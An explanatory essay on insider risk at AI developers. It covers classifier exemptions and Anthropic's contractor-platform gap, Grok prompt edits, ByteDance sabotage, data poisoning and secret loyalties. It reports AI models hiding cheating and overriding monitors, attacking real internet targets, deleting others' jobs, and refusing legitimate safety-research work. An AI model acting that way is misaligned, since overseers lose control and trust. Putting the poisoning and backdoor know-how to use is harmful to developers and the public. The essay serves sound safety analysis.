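# Human insiders and the safeguards on AI models

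## Safeguards in AI models and the people who can get behind them

AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they add filters and monitoring to catch what the training misses. These protections are designed for use by customers and the public. The developers' own employees, contractors and executives can often access a model with some or all of the protections absent.

A model that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released in two forms in 2026 illustrates the difference. Claude Fable 5, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block tasks in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity, according to the system card, the document that describes a new model's abilities and tests. The security newsletter Risky Business reports in *Anthropic lacks emotional intelligence* that when a prompt touches on cybersecurity, chemistry or biology,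 the safeguards send it to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. A customer who wants the stronger model's help with a pathogen therefore has to get the request past the extra safeguards and then past the refusals that Anthropic trained into the model itself.

An employee on the right team may face neither obstacle. While training an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic kept "helpful only" versions without safeguards alongside the standard one. It used one of them in a trial of how much the model helps people with virology protocols, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026).

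### The safeguards and who controls them

*Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), distinguishes an AI model from an AI system. The model is the trained neural network, including its architecture and weights. The weights are the numbers learned in training, and they are enough to run the model with suitable software and hardware. The system is the product built around the model. Of the usual safeguards, only refusal training is part of the model itself. The rest are part of the surrounding system, so moving the model elsewhere leaves them behind.

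In refusal training, the developer trains a model to decline harmful requests, and the resulting behavior is stored in the model's weights. Anthropic says in a disclosure about its Claude.ai service that it shapes Claude's behavior with human feedback and a "constitution", a written set of ethical principles. The teams that run training control this safeguard and can weaken it by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Research that Delaney and colleagues cite found that fine-tuning can damage a model's safety training even when nobody intends it to.

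The system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The developer writes one for its own products, and a business that builds on the model usually writes its own. A system prompt is ordinary text, so anyone with permission to edit it can change it in minutes.

Blocking classifiers are separate models that read the main model's inputs or outputs and stop whatever they classify as dangerous. The developer runs them on its own servers and decides whose traffic they cover. Some customers have legitimate reasons to work with dangerous material, and according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company manually vets the users it exempts from its classifiers. To find weaknesses, the company pays outsiders for flaws they report and uses red teams, which are people or models that attack a system on the developer's behalf.

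Monitoring works more slowly. The developer keeps records of use and searches them for abuse, often after the model has already answered. Anthropic gives internal designators to the actors it catches this way, and its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The last step is to ban the abuser's account, which the developer can do only if the records are good enough to find the person.

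The developer, rather than the customer, controls nearly all of an AI model's safeguards. In practice, particular people at the developer choose the training data, grant exemptions and decide which records are read.

Those people have legitimate reasons to run models with the protections off. A model that refuses every question about viruses will do badly on a virology test however much it knows, so a developer that wants to measure the danger needs a helpful-only model, one without refusal training. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic also used helpful-only versions of Mythos Preview in other tests, to isolate its raw capabilities. Refusals can also obstruct safety research. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic asked Claude to find new kinds of training data that make a model misbehave. Claude would improve existing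 methods but would not invent new ones, and staff discovered this only three days later, when they read through the notebook by hand.

Insiders often have access to models that are stronger than the public ones, as well as less restricted. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and Delaney and colleagues put the same gap for OpenAI's GPT-4 at roughly six months. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal Anthropic model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos and that the company does not plan to release.

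### Who counts as an insider

Security agencies worked out their definitions of an insider long before AI developers needed one. The US National Insider Threat Task Force wrote in 2012 of a person who uses authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the country's security. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, reduce this and similar definitions to two elements: the person has authorised access, and the person does something with it that can cause damage, on purpose or otherwise. At an AI developer, then, an insider is anyone with authorised access to the company's systems. (Pistillo and colleagues go on to argue that AI models with such access should count as insiders too. That is a separate problem from the human one, though similar controls apply to both.)

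Insiders are dangerous mostly because they have access. An outside attacker has to break in and then find out where things are. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on tampering with AI, points out that insiders start with valid credentials and already know the systems.

Insiders do harm in quite different ways:

- A **malicious** insider intends it. Delaney and colleagues mention personal grievances, misguided ideology, and espionage or sabotage for a foreign state.
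- A **careless** insider intends nothing of the kind. In a case that Mowshowitz takes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, an employee whose AI use nobody was monitoring gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The task involved starting further agents, and old instructions let those agents run unmonitored and without the usual permission checks. The company noticed when an agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident.
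- A **coerced** insider knows what is happening but acts under threat or pressure from someone else. Such a person may have passed every check when hired. Delaney and colleagues suggest that developers report whether they train staff to recognise coercion, and whether employees who think they are targets can report it in confidence.
- An **impersonated** insider may do nothing at all, because an intruder is using that person's account. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine Chinese intelligence officers in 2028 who trick several engineers at an AI company into giving up their credentials, and then use the company's own systems to learn how to slip poisoned data into a model's training.

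Strictly speaking, the intruder in the last case is an outsider, but a control that checks only the account and its permissions will give the intruder the same access as the engineer. Vetting and the threat of prosecution may deter some malicious insiders, but they do very little when an honest engineer's password is stolen or their agent is badly configured.

A person's position matters too. Regular staff go through the developer's own hiring checks and work under its managers. Contractors may work for an outside vendor that does its own vetting, and there can be many of them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people had access to the human feedback platforms on which Anthropic's biological classifiers failed to run for eleven months. Executives are few and may have less hands-on access than a junior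 engineer, but they have the authority to tell someone else to grant an exemption or change a model, and may manage the people who would otherwise object. Delaney and colleagues write of "employees or contractors", which in principle covers executives but does not distinguish their authority from other employees' access.

### What survives each kind of access

Delaney and colleagues describe insiders who misuse a model, modify it, or copy it out of the company. These acts roughly match three access tiers (groups of people with the same permissions): those who can query a model, those who can fine-tune it, and those who can read its weights. The match is only rough because a person can also change a system by editing its prompt or training data. The safeguards are much more effective in some of these cases than in others.

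| Safeguard | Using an unrestricted version | Changing the system | Copying the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Absent from a helpful-only model | Survives until someone retrains the model; fine-tuning can remove it | Travels with a copy of the public model, but the new holder can fine-tune it away |
| System prompt | Often gone, where staff can write their own | Gone, if the insider has permission to edit it | Gone; the new holder decides what to write |
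| Blocking classifiers | Survive only where the developer runs them on internal traffic | Survive unless the insider can also reconfigure them, but may miss hidden behaviour | Gone; they stay on the developer's servers |
| Monitoring of use | Survives if the developer records and reviews internal use | Covers later use of the changed model; catching the change itself takes other records | Gone once the copy runs elsewhere; only the act of copying can leave traces |
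| Account bans | Survive in the form of withdrawn staff access, once someone notices | Stop further changes but leave earlier ones in place | No effect on the copy |

An insider who only uses an unrestricted version of a model is still working on the developer's machines, so the developer can cut off access and can monitor the use if it chooses to make the effort. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, announced that the company had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. The company was also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. It acknowledged in its August risk report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that the monitoring still did not cover all employees.

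Changing the system is harder to classify, because the damage may reach people who don't know anything has happened. Banerjee and Aarne borrow information security's distinction between failures of confidentiality, such as theft, and failures of integrity, such as secret tampering. They think government and industry both pay too little attention to integrity. An insider might train in a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A more ambitious insider might attempt a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance the interests of some person or group without any trigger. Banerjee and Aarne consider basic backdoors feasible already, but think current models lack the abilities a sophisticated secret loyalty would need. In either case, the ordinary safeguards could all be running normally even though the model is no longer the one the developer meant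 to release.

Copying the weights is the most complete loss, because the model leaves the developer's control and whoever holds the copy can remove its refusals. Protection depends almost entirely on preventing the copy, and thus on the company's general security, which *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts at roughly level 3 on the five-level scale of the research organisation RAND.

### What tests against outsiders can prove

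A developer can argue that a model is safe by writing a safety case, which Delaney and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. It need not be a formal proof, but it should lay out the reasoning clearly enough for others to contest it.

They organise the evidence about insiders around means, motive and opportunity: whether a person has the skill and tools to do harm, whether the person is inclined to, and whether the company's controls leave a chance to do it undetected. Evidence that any one of the three is missing strengthens the case, but they advise developers not to rely on one alone.

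Much of the evidence that developers publish concerns outsiders trying to get past a model's safeguards. For ordinary chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's February report considers individuals or small groups with limited resources. The protections it lists include classifiers that red teams and paid outsiders have attacked, controls against theft of the weights, and a search for "universal jailbreaks", techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. But the same report, as quoted by Delaney and colleagues, puts "sophisticated insiders" out of scope because defending against them would take more security investment than the company had yet made.

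If skilled outside attackers spend months on a classifier and find no reliable way through, that is good evidence that it would stop a customer, and equally good evidence that it would stop an employee who uses the public version through the ordinary product. It is close to worthless as evidence about an employee whose requests never pass through the classifier. Mowshowitz makes a related point about Anthropic's filters. If someone told him they had got around the filters, he would think there was a good chance that they had avoided them entirely rather than found a jailbreak that gets through them.

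Tests of means apply better to insiders. When a developer gives volunteers a helpful-only model and measures how much it improves their work, it learns something about what an insider with similar skills could do with that model. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers compare these results with what publicly available models already offer. If the internal model adds almost nothing, it gives an insider little advantage over a member of the public, and its lack of refusals matters less. If it adds a lot, the developer has to show that its controls would stop an insider who doesn't need a jailbreak.

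## Using models that run without safeguards

Some employees and contractors have permission to use versions of a model that answer requests its safeguards would block for customers, so they do not need to steal or alter the model to get this help. The danger depends on how many people have such access, how carefully they were chosen, and whether anyone would notice if they misused it. Much of what the public knows about these questions comes from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covers the company's models up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic disclosed that tens of thousands of contractors had used its models for eleven months without one of its main safeguards against biological weapons.

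### Why unrestricted versions exist

Developers use versions without safeguards in their own tests and sometimes give outside testers access to them. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 without its normal safeguards and deliberately gave it internet access. Over four days the institute ran one challenge 122 times on several models, according to the security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In ten of the runs, a model acted on its own against real targets on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, running with its cybersecurity classifiers off, took the other two. The most serious was an attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Strangers' systems came under attack even though the testers had permission, a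 good reason for the test and no malicious intent.

Developers accept this kind of risk partly because outside testers are good at their job. Mowshowitz concludes from the August report that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the rest of Anthropic's efforts to find them.

Safety researchers sometimes want a model that behaves worse than the public one. In one Anthropic experiment, staff took an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 and trained it to chase high scores by any available means, to learn whether the habit would spread to other situations. When told that researchers would check for cheating, the model often tried to hide the cheating or override its monitor. Anthropic's February report also covers a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals, and Claude Gov, a variant for government customers. The company assessed the alignment of both separately from the standard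 models.

Other people get fewer restrictions because their legitimate work looks like an attack. People who defend software, for example, have to search for the same flaws as attackers. Mythos 5 has the same weights as the public Fable 5 but lacks its extra classifier coverage, and Anthropic offers it by invitation only, through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software. The Next Web reports that the programme found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. That is a large benefit, but it is also a fair indication of what the model could do for an attacker. Anthropic has to rely on the invitation list to prevent much of the misuse that the extra classifiers guard against in Fable 5.

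Biologists run into a similar problem. Mowshowitz describes the classifiers on Anthropic's newest models as draconian on everything biological, and classifiers that strict will catch plenty of ordinary research. The developer can loosen them for everyone or exempt the researchers it trusts.

### Internal use before release

Developers usually give new models to their staff first. Anthropic wrote in February that it had deployed Opus 4.6 inside the company before releasing it, as it had with its other frontier models. Staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it. This head start lasts indefinitely when the company never means to release the model.

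Anthropic is keeping Model 2 for internal use in this way. In a test described in the company's August report, Model 2 found the root cause of 62.8% of past problems from Anthropic's own research, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Its lead on Anthropic's general capability index was much smaller, about 1.5 points, which Mowshowitz reckons is worth a month of progress. He suspects that Anthropic built it mainly for internal work and did not bother with general skills. An employee with Model 2 therefore had a clear advantage over the public in AI research, but perhaps not much of one elsewhere. Neither result measures how much Model 2 would help someone make a weapon.

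The August report also describes the review Anthropic carries out before staff start using a new model. This review is much shorter than the one before a public release and consists mostly of discussions among senior people. Most of its evidence comes from earlier checkpoints, which are versions saved partway through training. For Model 2, the company began with a limited deployment in the parts of the business with better controls. Model 2 had not gone through the full set of pre-release tests at all, according to The Next Web.

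Anthropic defends the short review as a practical necessity, since many of the tests need a finished model and people using it. Mowshowitz suggests that the main review should perhaps come before wide internal use, if internal use is where the danger is greatest. His suggestion makes sense for misuse by insiders, because staff get the model when the company knows least about what it would enable them to do.

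### Exemptions for trusted users

An exemption turns a safeguard off for particular people only. In an assessment of its safeguards, Anthropic listed several ways that a threat actor might get lasting help from a model, including exploiting trusted users' exemptions, using private jailbreaks and stealing the weights. The company vets exempt users by hand, and in February it expected its access controls for exemptions to keep changing.

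Vetting a person is less reassuring when that person hands the work to an AI agent. An agent that browses the internet can come across a prompt injection, text an attacker has planted in the hope that the agent will treat it as instructions. If the agent's owner has an exemption, the attacker can use it too, without being vetted.

Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would get meaningful help with a biological weapon by hijacking an agent that is exempt from safeguards. Its most interesting argument, as ai.rud.is explains, is economic. Plenty of people would like free use of an expensive model for ordinary work. They could hijack any agent, including the great majority that have no exemption, so their task is easier than the weapon-maker's. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built a significant operation to do this, and Anthropic infers that hijacking agents reliably must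 be hard.

The inference is reasonable for large-scale hijacking. It is weaker for a patient attacker who wants one particular exempt account and doesn't need a cheap method. Even so, that attacker would probably need to keep control of the account for weeks, because Anthropic believes that serious help with a biological weapon takes repeated conversations over that long a period.

### Eleven months without classifiers

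Anthropic vetted only a small part of the exemptions by hand. On human feedback platforms, contractors talk to a model and judge its answers, and the developer uses their judgements in training. Anthropic began using classifiers to block help with biological weapons in May 2025, but did not apply them to these platforms until April 2026.

About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges, an average of roughly 2,700 each. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the model instead of only rating a fixed set of answers.

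The cause was a single flag on traffic from the platforms, which Anthropic meant only for internal use and which turned off blocking. A developer can have good reasons for such a setting, since its own testers would get little done if a classifier kept stopping them. But this flag also turned off logging of what the classifiers detected, so nothing went to the people who review suspicious traffic. The only remaining evidence was in the raw transcripts, which nobody had a reason to search. With no logs for the platforms' 50,000 users, reviewers would have seen much the same thing as if none of them had ever asked about pathogens.

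The flag did not affect refusal training, so contractors still faced whatever refusals the developer had trained into the model they were using. The second layer of safeguards, which Anthropic had added because refusals alone can fail, did not apply to them.

Outside vendors vetted these people. Anthropic concluded that many of the vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is the less demanding of its two weapons categories and concerns people with limited resources and known weapons. In a footnote, the company acknowledged that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Poor vetting is particularly risky for red-teamers, because asking a model for dangerous material is part of their job and attracts no suspicion.

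### What the review could and could not find

After learning of the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that humans had sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who work on the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them. Another 378 came from red-teaming exercises, and the remaining 62 had no obvious explanation.

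Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the same information could help with legitimate research or with building a weapon.

This is decent evidence that nobody used the platforms openly, over many conversations, to plan a biological weapon. It is weaker evidence against misuse by someone with a red-teaming job, the route Anthropic itself had identified. If one of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed it 92% of the time. If ten had been, the sample would still have missed all of them 43% of the time.

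Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Mowshowitz agrees that sustained help is more dangerous, but he thinks one short conversation could make a substantial difference to someone stuck on a single step.

The age of the models supports Anthropic's position. For most of the eleven months, the contractors were probably using models from 2025, and Anthropic cites a study of 2025 models that put their uplift, the improvement they make to people's work, at 1.42 times. Mowshowitz isn't much worried by a gain of that size. He worries more about models that let people do things they could not otherwise do. The models that arrived towards the end of the period were a good deal stronger.

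Very few people want to make a biological weapon, and there may have been none among these 50,000. In that case, the review would have found nothing however bad the controls were. The result is good news about those eleven months, but it is not evidence that the same access would be safe with other people or a more capable model.

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", without considering the human feedback platforms. In August it retroactively changed that rating to "low". (In a separate decision, the August report also raised the rating for misaligned AI from very low to low, mainly because of incidents in cybersecurity tests.) The company had already made a smaller correction in April. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview, it clarified that red-teamers had attacked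 one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. In both cases, the safeguards or the tests of them had covered less than the first version suggested.

The gap has received little outside scrutiny. In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers only that section. The reviewers worked only from the report's text, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, although it made no redactions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body at Anthropic, can demand an external review of the whole report but had not done so by the time of publication.

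### The contractors' API key

In April 2026, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to a second failure in the same part of its business. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a secret code that lets a program use a company's models. They then used models outside their assigned work. This access remained available for several weeks, and for roughly two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, running without blocking classifiers for biology.

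Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of hearing about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not get model weights or customer data, or breach the company's core networks. News outlets also reported contractor-related access to Anthropic's models in April 2026, but they may have been describing this incident, so their reports are not good evidence of another one.

Ninety minutes is fast, but that time is counted from the tip, which came from someone outside the company. By then the contractors had already had weeks.

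These contractors went looking for access they were not supposed to have, whereas the 50,000 used access that Anthropic had given them and could hardly have known that a classifier was missing. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low. Mowshowitz also thinks it unlikely that anyone was working on biological weapons. He says his main worry would be distillation, in which someone trains another model on the original model's answers. The new model may then have some of the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards.

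Whatever they wanted, the episode makes it harder to rely on the good character of contractors in general. At least a few people at the vendors were willing to break the rules to use a better model, and they were working there while the biological classifiers were not running on any of the vendors' traffic.

### Finding exemptions that nobody meant to grant

Anthropic's list of vetted users may well have been accurate about the people it included, but it omitted others who could get past the classifiers, and the company did not know this for eleven months. A developer has to examine its traffic to find out who is actually exempt.

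*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an engineering commentary on the August report, describes several remedies. The simplest is to separate the two functions that the flag controlled together, so that turning off a block never turns off the log. Another is to periodically run known bad inputs through the system and check that it catches them. If Anthropic had run such a test through a contractor's account in June 2025, it could have found the gap ten months earlier.

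Tests like that only help on the routes that somebody thinks to test. Anthropic had not thought of its feedback platforms as a risk, and the same test on the public product would presumably have passed every time. The commentary's third remedy is better suited to this problem. An independent service records every request before it reaches the model, and the developer regularly compares those records with the model's outputs. For classifiers, the developer would compare the number of requests that the models answered with the number that the classifiers checked. A shortfall of 133 million would be hard to miss, even if nobody had guessed in advance where the gap might be.

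Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were other, similar problems still to find. Mowshowitz thinks this is the right thing to worry about, given how long the mistake lasted and how many people it covered. Anthropic's logging of its employees' AI agents also had gaps.

Anthropic says it published these failures partly to prompt other developers to check for the same ones. The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. OpenAI had disclosed cases of models escaping from their tests, but those concern what a model does, not who can use it. OpenAI has versions that run with classifiers off, since AISI tested one, but a developer's silence doesn't show whether such versions have reached people it never meant to exempt. Anthropic's own February report contained nothing about the feedback platforms, although the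 gap was already nine months old.

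## Changing system prompts, training data or weights

Insiders can also change a model for everyone who uses it. Anyone who can read a system prompt can spot an edit to it. A change made in training is harder to find because it is stored somewhere in the model's billions of weights, which nobody can fully interpret.

### Edits to Grok's system prompt

The best-documented edits are to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In February 2025, users noticed a line in Grok's system prompt that told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone, believing it would help (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture.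 The company removed the line once people pointed it out, and Babuschkin said Musk had not been involved.

By this account the employee was careless rather than malicious. Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should, since users could read the prompt and had caught the problem. He was partly right, but one employee had still been able to rewrite a public chatbot's instructions alone, and xAI removed the line only after outsiders complained.

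At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. For a few hours, the bot kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever people asked it. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a question about a baseball player's statistics.

xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's statement, in which xAI admitted that its existing review process for prompt changes "was circumvented" but did not explain how. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and to set up a round-the-clock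 team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

xAI did not name anyone. The Grok account did tell a user that "some rogue employee" was responsible, but a chatbot's reply is poor evidence about what happened inside the company that runs it. The better evidence is xAI's promise of checks on its own employees, which suggests that one of them made the edit.

### Approved changes that went wrong

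In early July 2025, xAI itself changed Grok's system prompt to tell the chatbot to assume that media viewpoints are biased. Users complained of a rightward tilt (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). Like the February instruction, this one told Grok which sources to distrust, but xAI stood behind it and disowned the February one.

A much worse failure followed within days. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and described in detail how to break into a user's home. xAI traced this to a code update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, which accidentally restored retired instructions and was live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that it found the cause by experimenting with the instructions to see which lines produced the behaviour. It blamed lines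 that told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

xAI blamed no employee this time. In a letter to members of Congress, which Jewish Insider obtained, the company's head of legal affairs called the episode "a bug, plain and simple". The letter described the update as unintended and stated that xAI had not altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning. Some outsiders had suspected something more deliberate, because Musk had announced on 4 July that Grok was much improved. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked the behaviour to an update over the weekend, before the one that xAI later identified. Nobody outside the company can settle this, though the company's explanation is specific and fits the way the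 bot behaved.

A rule against unauthorised edits would have applied to the February and May edits. It would not have covered the instruction on media bias, which was company policy, and probably not the code update, which someone presumably had permission to make. Testing the finished product before release could catch accidents like the one on 7 July, and xAI says it has since added such tests.

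It is harder to tell whether xAI kept its promises from May. In July a group of lawmakers asked the company which checks it had put in place to stop unreviewed prompt changes (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). xAI did publish its prompts, but the programmer Simon Willison noticed that a line the company blamed for the July outburst did not appear in the published history. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Until that happens, readers can check only the prompt xAI has posted, which may not be the one Grok is using.

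The Pentagon had just agreed a $200 million contract for a version of Grok when a separate group of House Democrats asked it whether Musk could "unilaterally access, modify, or influence" the model. The distinction between authorised and unauthorised edits means little if an executive can overrule the reviewers, because almost any edit the executive wants can then be authorised.

People discovered all of these episodes because they could read the prompt or because the output was bizarre. A subtler edit, such as one that slightly favoured one supplier's products, might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often insiders change prompts, though they give a better idea of how easily insiders can do so.

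### Sabotage, backdoors and secret loyalties

Someone can undo a change to a system prompt by restoring the old text, but a change made in training stays in the weights and is present in every copy of the model, including those used by customers who write their own prompts.

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish attacks that make a model worse, which they call model sabotage, from attacks that make it work for somebody else. A saboteur might want a rival's model to be less intelligent, less capable as an agent or more expensive to run. The developer has a good chance of noticing the sabotage, because it constantly measures how well its models perform.

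Banerjee and Aarne call the other kind of attack subversion, and it leaves the model working well. The crudest version is a consistent political slant. It could do a lot of harm in a model that a whole government uses, but evaluators can find it by asking about enough political subjects. A backdoor is harder to find because it has no effect until its trigger appears. Their example is a military drone that works normally until it sees a particular visual marker, and then fails to engage the target.

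A model with a secret loyalty would choose when to act on it and hide what it was doing. Banerjee and Aarne think an attacker might use the same technique to create a simple backdoor in one model and a secret loyalty in a more capable one. They thought models were not yet capable enough for secret loyalties but did not present this as lasting reassurance, and models have since become much better at working independently.

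Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, explain why somebody might want an AI system to have a secret loyalty. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems do the same jobs, a small group that controls them needs far fewer people to cooperate. A secret loyalty would be especially useful to such a group because an army or a government might adopt the systems without knowing whom they served.

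The argument depends on institutions giving AI systems real authority, and on the loyalty surviving every check between the training run and the coup. Both conditions are uncertain. The loyalty is more likely to survive if the people planning the coup also run the company that does the checking, which is why Davidson and colleagues worry particularly about the leaders of AI projects. Banerjee and Aarne also worry about senior leaders, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. They add that junior engineers deserve attention too, because they handle training data and weights every day and fewer people watch what they do.

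Overall, Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely to attack a model's integrity and foreign states as the most likely. These categories overlap because a foreign state may recruit an insider.

### The ByteDance intern

The best-known accusation of sabotage at an AI developer is against a doctoral student who was an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024 ByteDance announced that the intern had maliciously interfered with the training of a model that summer. It had dismissed the intern in August. The intern had worked in the commercialisation technology team, which handles advertising technology, according to Chen, in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*.

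ByteDance then sued the intern in a court in Beijing's Haidian district, seeking 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. It alleged that the intern tampered with code in June and July 2024 because of unhappiness with how the company allocated resources. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the intern repeatedly denied any involvement.

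According to rumours on Chinese social media, the sabotage affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims exaggerated and denied any effect on its online services or other commercial projects, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024). Futurism reported that anonymous commenters who seemed to know the company disputed its version but offered no proof. ByteDance had reasons to understate the damage in public and overstate it in court. Even so, it asked the court for only about a million dollars, which legal experts thought was in line with direct losses such as wasted computing power.

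It is firmly established that ByteDance dismissed the intern and went to court, but no ruling seems to have become public. The company's claims about the intern's responsibility and motive remain allegations.

Even if everything ByteDance alleged is true, this attack was fairly mild. The company accused the intern of disrupting a research project, not of planting hidden behaviour in a product. Tampering that makes training fail has a good chance of being noticed, because researchers want to know why their experiments don't work. Yet the alleged tampering continued into a second month, and the accused was an intern with none of an executive's authority.

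### Where poisoned data can enter

Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public internet. In post-training, which includes refusal training, developers use smaller sets of examples and ratings to turn the model into a useful assistant.

Outsiders can poison the pre-training data by putting text where the developer is likely to collect it. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous security researcher with no access to DeepSeek, placed malicious text in public code repositories. The text ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and users could then get past the model's guardrails. But outsiders have little control over whether such an attack works, because the developer may filter the text out or never collect it, and the model may not learn the intended behavior from it.

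Most post-training data comes from private sources, so an attacker usually needs inside access to poison it. But some post-training datasets are public, and developers sometimes train on feedback from ordinary users, who could try to skew it together. An insider still has better odds than an outsider, because the insider can learn how the developer checks its data. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that developers check post-training data less strictly, because people know the internet contains hostile material but are less inclined to suspect a dataset that a colleague made.

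People with "inside access" include contractors and data vendors as well as employees. The contractors on Anthropic's human feedback platforms each slightly influenced training through their ratings. Vendors that sell data to developers also influence training, and Banerjee and Aarne recommend extra scrutiny of anything a developer buys from them.

An attacker can bypass the developer's training process by replacing the legitimate model's weights with those of a poisoned model trained elsewhere. Inspecting the developer's training data would reveal nothing wrong, because the poisoned model never learned from it. The attacker needs write access to the systems where the developer stores or serves its models, and the staff with that access may not be the ones who prepare training data.

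Cruder tampering with the weights is easier to catch. If someone adds random noise to them, the model suddenly gets worse at predicting text, and the developer can see the drop by comparing the model with earlier saved versions. But a well-made replacement could perform as well as the original, so this comparison might miss it.

### How little data it takes

An insider may be able to create a backdoor by corrupting a very small share of a model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, which Banerjee and Aarne cite, Souly and colleagues (2025) mixed poisoned documents into the pre-training data of models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor at every size, although the largest models learned from roughly twenty times as much text as the smallest. For the largest models,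 the poisoned documents made up only one or two millionths of that text.

Souly and colleagues found that the success of a poisoning attack depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. It had been natural to assume that an attacker needed a fixed percentage, which would have made bigger models safer because nobody could supply enough documents. Banerjee and Aarne also cite a study of 24 advanced models by Bowen and colleagues, in which larger models picked up harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data more quickly than smaller ones.

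The backdoor in the 250-document experiment made a model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared, which is about the simplest hidden behaviour there is. A secret loyalty would have to be far more complicated, and nobody has shown that 250 documents could teach one. Souly and colleagues also tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, and leading models are many times larger. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison a model of any size. That may well be true, but it is an extrapolation from smaller models.

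A developer can't rely on volume to protect it from its own staff, because one person could produce 250 documents in the ordinary course of work.

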